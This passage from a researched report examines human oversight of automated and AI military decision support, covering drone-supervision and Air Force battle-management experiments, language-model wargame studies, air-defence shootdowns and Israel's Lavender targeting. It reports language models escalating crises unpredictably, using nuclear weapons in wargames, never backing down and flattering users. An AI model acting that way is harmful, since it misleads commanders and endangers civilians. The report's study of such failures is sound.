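Participants scored points for destroying the right targets on time and lost points for mistakes. In the fast session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the recommendation group, but not significantly higher than the other two. The recommendation group struggled because it kept asking for delays. The software showed its members conflicts far in the future, so they tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected drones that needed help at once. Mitchell and colleagues found the group's poor performance surprising, because the recommendation version came closest to the approval mode that had worked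 well for Ruff and colleagues. But its recommendations were about timing, not whether to fire, so the two results are compatible.

The simulator also tested whether participants could stop a wrong action. During each session, a red message with a sound alert announced that a target was now off limits. A participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy that target.

| Session | Changes of plan | Nominal chances of a wrong strike, all 12 people | Wrong strikes |
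|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| Fast | 13 | 36 | 7 (19%) |

The number of chances is nominal because the actual number depended on how each person played. Participants made significantly more wrong strikes in the fast session, as the workload models predict. The manual group made the most wrong strikes, followed by the veto group, but the differences between groups were far from significant. With only three people in each group, one person's poor performance could change the order.

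The veto group faced a nominal 15 cancelled targets and correctly stopped the software 13 times. Participants used the veto button for five of those stops and removed the target from the drone's plan for the other eight, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the situation and were not just clicking on warnings. They also conclude that the same people became complacent about firing, because they failed to stop some of the wrong strikes. The group was too small to show which tendency would be stronger among trained crews.

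Observers rated the veto group's situation awareness as the best of the four for understanding the current situation, but no better for projecting what would happen next. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. The rating depended partly on how long drones waited at a target because the operator had lost track of them. In the veto group, the software fired on time whether or not anyone was paying attention, so its members could hardly lose points that way. Mitchell and colleagues also asked participants questions during the game, such as how many targets would come due in the next five minutes, but dropped this measure because it did not agree with the observers' ratings.

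Veto mode did not free much attention either. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare mental capacity by how quickly people answered messages, and on average the veto group answered as slowly as the manual group. The researchers suggest that people who no longer fire the weapons have to work harder to keep track of what is happening.

Operators' loss of awareness also limits how many drones one person can supervise. In the MIT simulator, it caused 63 percent of the drones' waiting time in the slow session and 72 percent in the fast one. One overloaded operator left a drone circling for over seven minutes, and the drone missed its three remaining targets. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* includes such delays in a mathematical model of how many drones one person can control. Including them cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent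 even in a highly automated veto mode.

The Air Force's 2025 and 2026 exercises test how software can help prepare decisions that people then make. They do not repeat the comparison between approval and veto.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force calls these exercises Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend a week or two building AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. According to Executive Gov, battle managers work through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new tools. Crews that always use the AI second have had more practice by then, which could account for some of their improvement. Mitchell and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of their slow and fast sessions.

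| Experiment | Result for speed and quantity | Result for soundness |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | With the tools, crews dealt with twice as many problems and had three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Staff: 3 options in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with staff, but some options would not work |
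| DASH 3, September 2025 | Staff: about 19 minutes. Software: under one minute | Best tool: 97% of options sound. Staff: 48% |

The Air Force measured all of these results itself and has an interest in the programme's success. Breaking Defense took the DASH 1 figures from an Air Force press release that called them an initial analysis. In DASH 2, researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, according to *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* by Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs. The article gives figures for speed, quantity and accuracy but none for workload.

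The task in DASH 2 was to choose the best available weapon for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person checking 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice the software would have to pick a shortlist.

TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that Henley's account of the experiment differs in tone from Major General Robert Claude's. Henley quotes a colonel saying that DASH 2 had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Claude told reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both descriptions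 can be accurate, because software as accurate as the staff will still make mistakes if the staff do.

Someone has to check the software's options for subtle mistakes, which reduces the gain in speed. Breaking Defense calculated that the software produced options about 400 times as fast as the staff. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each of the software's options, while staff check their own options as they write them. Each option takes 61 seconds with the software and 320 seconds without it, so the software is about five times as fast. That is still a large gain, but the officer would have to skip the checks to get the full 400-fold gain.

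DASH 3 tested broader plans, such as how to strike a distant target, move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting Navy ship. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's options were sound, compared with 48 percent of the staff's. If those figures held in real operations, a commander would do better to accept the tool's plans unchecked than to rely on unaided staff.

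Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems spanning air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most participants had experience only of air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified approximations because real performance data is classified. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

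The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that its program could use. A headquarters in a fast-moving war may have no time for that preparation. The 97 percent is the result of the tool that the Air Force identified as best after the test, but an army has to choose its software before it knows which product will do best. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", so it is hard to know whether the remaining 3 percent were wasteful or dangerous.

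DASH 3 also provided little evidence on the kind of error Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so human organisers announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool could therefore score 97 percent without showing that it would choose the right sensor for fog.

These experiments do not show how well people can override such a tool. By the formula for a useful human check, a reviewer of recommendations that are 97 percent sound must be more than 32 times as likely to reject an unsound one as a sound one. A list of options makes this standard easier to meet, because rejecting a sound plan does little harm when the next one on the list is also sound. But if errors are independent, about a quarter of ten-option lists would contain at least one unsound plan. The published accounts give no figure for how often battle managers noticed the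 unsound plans.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She evidently noticed faults and expected to correct them. She also said that she had come to trust the system more, but nobody can tell whether that was justified without a record of the faults she and her colleagues missed.

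In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger, two-week experiment called MASH, in which participants combined several AI tools (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions and that analysis was continuing (Host 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Combining tools creates a new problem for the person in charge, because one tool's mistake can become the next tool's input. Producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If software performed all 13, and each step independently had a 97 percent chance of being sound, only 67 percent of finished plans would be free of error.

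### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco reported the most widely repeated figure about Maven, that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the efficiency of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The claim comes from the corps' own experience with the software, not from a controlled trial in which two cells worked on the same targets.

Kahn and colleagues repeat the comparison in their study of West Point cadets, but they cite Probasco, so their account is not an independent measurement. They add that the corps used Maven to cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. The two headcounts also differ by a factor of 100, but that does not establish a time saving, because a cell with a hundredth of the people could take just as long over each target.

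The headcounts may not cover the same work either. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff the older cell needed to work effectively. The newer cell also depends on people outside it, including sensor crews and the developers who maintain the algorithms. If the larger figure includes such people and the smaller one does not, the real saving is less than a hundredfold.

Even a much smaller reduction in staff would change how errors get caught. Suppose three people in a large cell review each target before approval, and each independently catches half of the wrong ones. One in eight wrong targets then gets through. If a smaller cell has only one such reviewer, half of the wrong targets get through. Better software could make up for the lost reviewers by proposing fewer wrong targets, but the efficiency figure does not show whether it did.

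Exercises are a good way to measure how often a cell rejects the software's wrong proposals, because the organisers can place the targets themselves and so know which vehicles are decoys, ambulances or friendly trucks. They could count how many of these the software proposed and how many of those the cell rejected.

### Language models as players and advisers

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and an umpire or a computer works out the consequences. Researchers have used wargames to study whether language models tend to escalate conflicts, which means making them more intense or extending them to new areas. Moving from a blockade to missile strikes is an example. This matters for decision support because a headquarters could ask a language model to suggest its next move or predict the enemy's.

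*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models by putting them in charge of eight fictional countries. On each turn, the models chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The three scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular crisis. All five models escalated at times, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. They rarely used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a base model, which had not had the additional training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and safe.

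In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts to play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had language models simulate such teams in separate runs. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts, but the models could be more aggressive and differed in the specific actions they chose. Some of the differences depended on the instructions and the choice of model.

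Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare but did happen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This pattern is worrying because the main attraction of AI decision support is speed.

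These rates are not directly comparable with those of Rivera and colleagues because the games had different rules and scenarios. Companies have also released newer models since Payne's study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends such testing beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

#### Different answers to the same question

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally chooses each word partly at random. The jumps that Rivera and colleagues saw are therefore a problem for a commander who asks only once. Suppose a model recommends a strike in two out of ten runs and restraint in the other eight. A commander who asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing the strike recommendation. If 50 headquarters each asked once with the same evidence, about ten would receive advice to attack.

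If a commander asks a model the same question several times, conflicting answers are a useful warning. Agreement is less informative, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Lamparth and colleagues found that each model behaved fairly consistently from move to move but that the models differed from one another. An army's choice of supplier could therefore affect how aggressive the advice is, and a commander who used only one model would not notice.

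#### Advice that the commander wants to hear

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with the user. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recounts an older case of a ruler seeking reassurance. King Croesus asked an oracle whether he should attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He took this ambiguous answer as encouragement, went to war and destroyed his own empire.

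A commander who asks a chatbot to confirm that a plan will work may get a similar result with more supporting detail. Probasco and colleagues also worry about products that resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy". A conversational interface encourages operators to treat the software like a human companion and to use it for tasks on which it hasn't been tested.

The wargames provide little direct evidence about flattery, because the models had no commander to please. The closest evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who had models write team discussions. The simulated players agreed with each other far too easily, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. Staff who never disagree are little help to a commander who has missed something. To test for flattery, researchers could give a model the same evidence twice, once from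 a commander who favours a strike and once from one who opposes it, and check whether its estimate of civilian harm changes.

#### Nobody in the game to say no

None of these three studies measured how often a person with an override would let a model's bad decision through. In the games run by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, models made the moves for every country. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play separately. The results are evidence only about the quality of the models' decisions.

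The most alarming results may be the easiest for a person to correct. Few presidents would approve a nuclear strike merely because a program suggested it. Smaller steps are harder to judge. Raising an alert level, moving a ship closer or striking one more radar site can each look reasonable, and a commander who approves all three may have escalated a crisis without seeing a recommendation to do so. To notice this, the commander would need to see how far the earlier steps had moved the conflict, as well as the recommendation under review.

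A government might weaken its own override on purpose. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A leader who cannot be talked out of a response may deter an enemy, but also cannot call off the response if the warning was false.

#### Whether games reward drama

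The main objection to these results is that wargames encourage dramatic choices. Language models are trained on novels and histories, which give more space to crises that escalate than to crises that fade away. Giving players a list of weapons also encourages them to use those weapons. Nobody dies when a game ends in a nuclear exchange, and a model may behave differently if the prompt reads like fiction. Some of these influences also affect human players.

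The artificial setting cannot by itself explain why the models were sometimes more aggressive than the human experts in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, because the experts played the same scenario and also knew that nobody would die. Rivera and colleagues also saw escalation in the scenario that began without a crisis. Models in the same game behaved differently from one another, which suggests that their training matters as well as the rules.

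A real crisis would also reach a language model largely as text, such as intelligence reports, messages and orders. If a model has learned to continue such text as a story that builds to a climax, it could do the same when the reports are real. It could instead be more careful if the prompt made clear that lives were at stake. Games alone cannot show which is more likely.

The objection applies more strongly to using the percentages as forecasts. A 95 percent rate of nuclear use in Payne's games does not mean that a government advised by the same models would have a 95 percent chance of using nuclear weapons. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. That is difficult even for conventional war. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that, apart from those based on physics, few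 tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. It is harder for nuclear crises because there have been only a handful to compare with the games.

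## What investigations of air-defence accidents found

Air-defence crews have used automated systems in combat since the 1980s, and some have shot down airliners or friendly jets. Investigators can often establish afterwards what the machine showed, what the crew believed and how long anyone had to stop the attack. In 1988, sailors on the cruiser USS Vincennes reported a diving fighter while their system recorded a climbing airliner. In 2003, Patriot missile crews accepted a computer's false reports of incoming missiles. In 2024, sailors on the cruiser USS Gettysburg did not know that their equipment was failing to identify friendly jets.

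### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airliners and military jets shared the Bandar Abbas airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

For the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared data tapes from the USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracks and other data on the crew's displays but did not identify types of aircraft. Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire, so the ship was in approval mode.

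| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Only a code of the type airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway | Off the usual route and turning to attack |

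The false identification came first. An operator selected the flight as it left the airport and sent it a coded query. The area from which his equipment picked up replies did not move with the aircraft, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. He received a military reply, which Fogarty's team thought could have come from an aircraft on the ground there, and announced a possible F-14.

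About a minute later, an officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. He had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 15 miles, the sailor coordinating the air picture began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire.

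One reading of this evidence is that people rejected correct data. The coordinator's own console showed the aircraft climbing, as did the one directly in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who passed on the false reports without looking at it. He told investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

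The other interpretation is that the displays misled the crew. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller consoles. Rogers did not normally use his own console, and his large screen was set to show the gunboats. The flight's track number had also changed from 4474 to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator who called up the old number got data for a different aircraft 110 miles away. Investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but anyone who still used the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays so that vital data appeared on the large screens.

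Each reading explains different people's mistakes. The equipment's design helps explain the F-14 report and why Rogers did not see the climb himself, but not why the adviser failed to check a number in front of him. Checking it would have taken a few seconds of the 20 or 30 available. The coordinator's mistake may have had both causes, since Fogarty's team thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

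A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. The captain of the Sides, a US frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but it was not going to pass close to his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

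### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing its two crew members. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery's equipment. The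 battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The crew therefore saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, with little outside information and about one minute to decide. The British board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

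Patriot's semi-automatic setting is a form of approval mode, and its automatic setting is a form of veto mode. The British account describes a crew that decided to fire on the Tornado. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the accident, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so units kept the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This improvised approval step meant that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

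That step failed in the second accident. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so he had unknowingly approved a launch, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

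After launch, the only remaining way to prevent the hit was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley disagrees, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. He does not say how many seconds they had, so it is unclear from his account whether an abort was realistic.

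The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board found three shortcomings behind the accidents: the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit conditions in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

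This imbalance makes even rare mistakes important. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were two million such observations, and the computer mistook the aircraft for a missile in one of every million. If it also detected nine real missiles, it would raise 11 alarms, of which two, or 18 percent, would be false. A crew told only that the system is right about friendly aircraft 999,999 times in a million would trust its alarms far too much.

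The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also recommended fixing identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, which would leave operators fewer false alarms to catch.

### Training and loss of skill

Hawley argues that Patriot's operators could not have supervised it well even with more authority. The Army asked his laboratory to investigate after Major General Michael Vane wondered how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem to decisions the Army and its suppliers had made years earlier.

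Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works in crowded airspace, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Under early guidance, units were not to use it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War then encouraged the Army to rely on automation.

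Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach operator training. Meanwhile, the Army shortened training and put less experienced people in key posts. Instructors focused on set drills, so crews could become very good at them without learning to question a track. The Army's board of inquiry judged that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training.

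Some officers' skills for keeping track of all aircraft had "atrophied" during 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Newer operators had trained only under this system and had never acquired those skills, much as Bainbridge had feared for the generation that followed the first manual operators. Refresher courses might help the officers whose skills had atrophied, but the newer operators would need to learn them from the beginning.

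Hawley had warned about these problems in 1992, so he has an interest in an explanation that proves him right. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. No comparison shows that better-trained crews would have stopped either shot. A well-trained crew without the second IFF code or a link to headquarters would still have had little reason to doubt the missile symbol.

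After the accidents, instructors began using cases like those from Iraq to teach operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that operators still moved on before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He concluded that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is fully automated in practice, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

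He also warns against trusting the system too little. After the second accident, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile allows, so Patriot was effectively unable to defend against them. The units fired no more missiles, and by luck there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who insisted on checking each track could be overwhelmed.

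### The Gettysburg and its own side's jets

On 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

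The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power research centre, points out that both the ship and the jets had modern IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both systems had been failing on the cruiser, and that the IFF trouble included a software problem that also affected other ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes the planning and the delayed response.

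| Part of the defence | Technical failure | Human failure |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults | Sailors did not report the faults properly |
| Link 16 | Weeks of poor performance and a three-hour outage that evening | Sailors assumed it was working |
| Radar picture | Trouble with the radar on an early-warning aircraft | None identified: the ship had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter |
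| Plan for the jets' return | None identified | The air-defence plan did not reach every unit, and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Stopping the fire | None identified | Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored |

New operators took over in the ship's combat information centre during a shift change while the jets were returning, and they did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw unknown contacts where a working system would have shown friendly ones. A missing IFF reply is useful evidence only if the equipment can receive replies, so operators who knew about the fault would have had good reason to look for other evidence. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly.

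The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report. An order would have had to take effect within about a minute to prevent the second launch. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, who had lost track of the situation and whose team could not help him regain it. They also faulted the crew for not voicing concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, which limited the ships' chances to practise together.

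The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up to correct one another) and poor cohesion. It names no technical cause for this accident, but a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The crew could have prevented the shootdown despite the faults, but working IFF would probably have prevented it without anyone having to notice a mistake.

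### Why neither more trust nor less is a safe rule

The Vincennes's crew needed to give more weight to the data from Aegis, which had the correct altitude in 1988, while the Patriot crews needed to give less weight to the computer's label. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in some cases and done harm in others.

| Event | If people had trusted the system more | If people had trusted the system less |
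|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | They might have noticed the climb and held fire | They might have doubted the F-14 signal, but also the correct altitude |
| Tornado, 2003 | They would still have fired | They might have waited long enough for the label to change |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The launchers would not have been on standby, so the system could have fired sooner | Commanders were already cautious, but a misunderstood order defeated the precaution |
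| Nine Iraqi missiles, 2003 | They would still have fired | They might have fired too late |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | They would still have lacked the friendly identification | They might have looked for other evidence |

Within a few minutes, the Vincennes's crew trusted one doubtful signal from the IFF equipment and then overlooked accurate altitude data on their consoles. Crews therefore need to know which parts of a system are reliable at any given moment. A notice that IFF was faulty would have helped the Gettysburg's new shift more than advice to be sceptical. Patriot operators needed to know about the misclassifications found in tests.

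Even with better information, a captain who always waits for certainty will shoot down fewer airliners but may lose the ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers had the Stark in mind a year later, when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

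### What accident records leave out

Investigators study overrides that fail, but successful ones usually leave nothing to investigate. Suppose Patriot's computer produced 100 false missile tracks in 2003 and crews rejected 98 of them. They would have caught 98 percent of the errors. If it produced only two and crews fired at both, they would have caught none. The public record would contain the same two accidents in either case. Hawley reports an 18 percent error rate for US Patriot engagements, two out of 11, but this rate counts only the times a missile was launched, so it does not measure how well crews screened the computer's alarms.

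Accident reports do record some instances of restraint. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, and the Gettysburg did not shoot at the third jet. In the month before the Vincennes accident, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Fogarty's team did not reconstruct how crews resolved those encounters. Doing so could have shown which checks worked and how often crews nearly made a mistake.

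Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because investigators know from the start that the target was friendly or civilian, and the clues pointing that way stand out. Hawley makes this objection to the reprimand over the F/A-18. Even senior officers with the same evidence can disagree about blame. Crist censured the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser for not checking the altitude, but Crowe found no culpability and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

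Witnesses' memories can change too. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet before or during the attack, but the tapes showed that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Recordings help to correct such memories, but they have gaps. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

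Armed forces also have reputations to protect when they investigate themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public statements. Crowe had wrongly said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's report corrected both claims, which counts in the inquiry's favour. Redactions hide many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg case, so outsiders cannot fully check how the Navy divided the blame.

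These systems also differ from newer AI. Patriot classified targets by criteria that people had written, so British investigators could identify which criteria the Tornado had met and recommend tightening them. An image classifier that learned from examples has no such written criteria, and its mistakes may change after retraining. Investigators might find that it had mislabelled a truck but not why. To reproduce the mistake, they would need the exact version of the model and the images it received.

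The human failures depend less on the type of software. A new shift can be unaware of a fault in a learned classifier just as it can be unaware of one in an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The time pressure applies to fewer cases. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide is a close comparison for someone controlling an interceptor, but a poor one for a cell that has all afternoon to examine a building.

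## What records from recent wars show

After an air-defence accident, investigators can compare a ship's recordings with its crew's testimony. But armed forces have kept secret most such records of the decision-support systems they used in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Somalia, so outsiders rely on anonymous interviews, official statements, and counts of strikes and deaths. This evidence covers real decisions, on a much larger scale than any experiment. It suggests that the number of deaths depended more on the limits commanders set in advance than on how carefully operators checked each target.

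### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The system called the Gospel proposed buildings, sometimes dozens in a day according to Common Dreams, while Lavender marked people.

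According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with suspected militants. The dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers, which could have raised the scores of people like them. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person returned home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

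In the early weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just long enough to confirm the person was male. The officers knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases.

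The 20-second check could catch very few of those errors, because it did not require officers to establish whether the person was a militant. If 10 percent of the 37,000 markings were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and any man among them would have passed, however alert the officer was. Automation bias may have contributed, but the procedure alone would explain the result.

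The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own habit. Later accounts generalise it. Lamensch's *AI at War*, for example, describes approvals in under 20 seconds as frequent. One officer's habit does not show how long others took, or whether practice changed after the first weeks. Fortune noted that it could not verify the anonymous sources.

The Israeli military denies that software chose whom to kill. In 2024 it denied using AI to identify militants and called its programs tools for analysts. It says only a commander can order a strike, after lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers have reviewed the proposed target. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported in September 2026 that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight because civilians unexpectedly appeared near the target.

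Those diversions are successful aborts, a kind of override that accident records tend to omit. Calculating how often aborts worked would also require counting the strikes in which civilians appeared and the missile continued. The military acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that people make more mistakes when they have less time to understand what is happening. It cited the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck and the air force had minutes to protect them.

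The military's account and the officers' account can both be true, because a commander who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

### The harm that commanders accepted in advance

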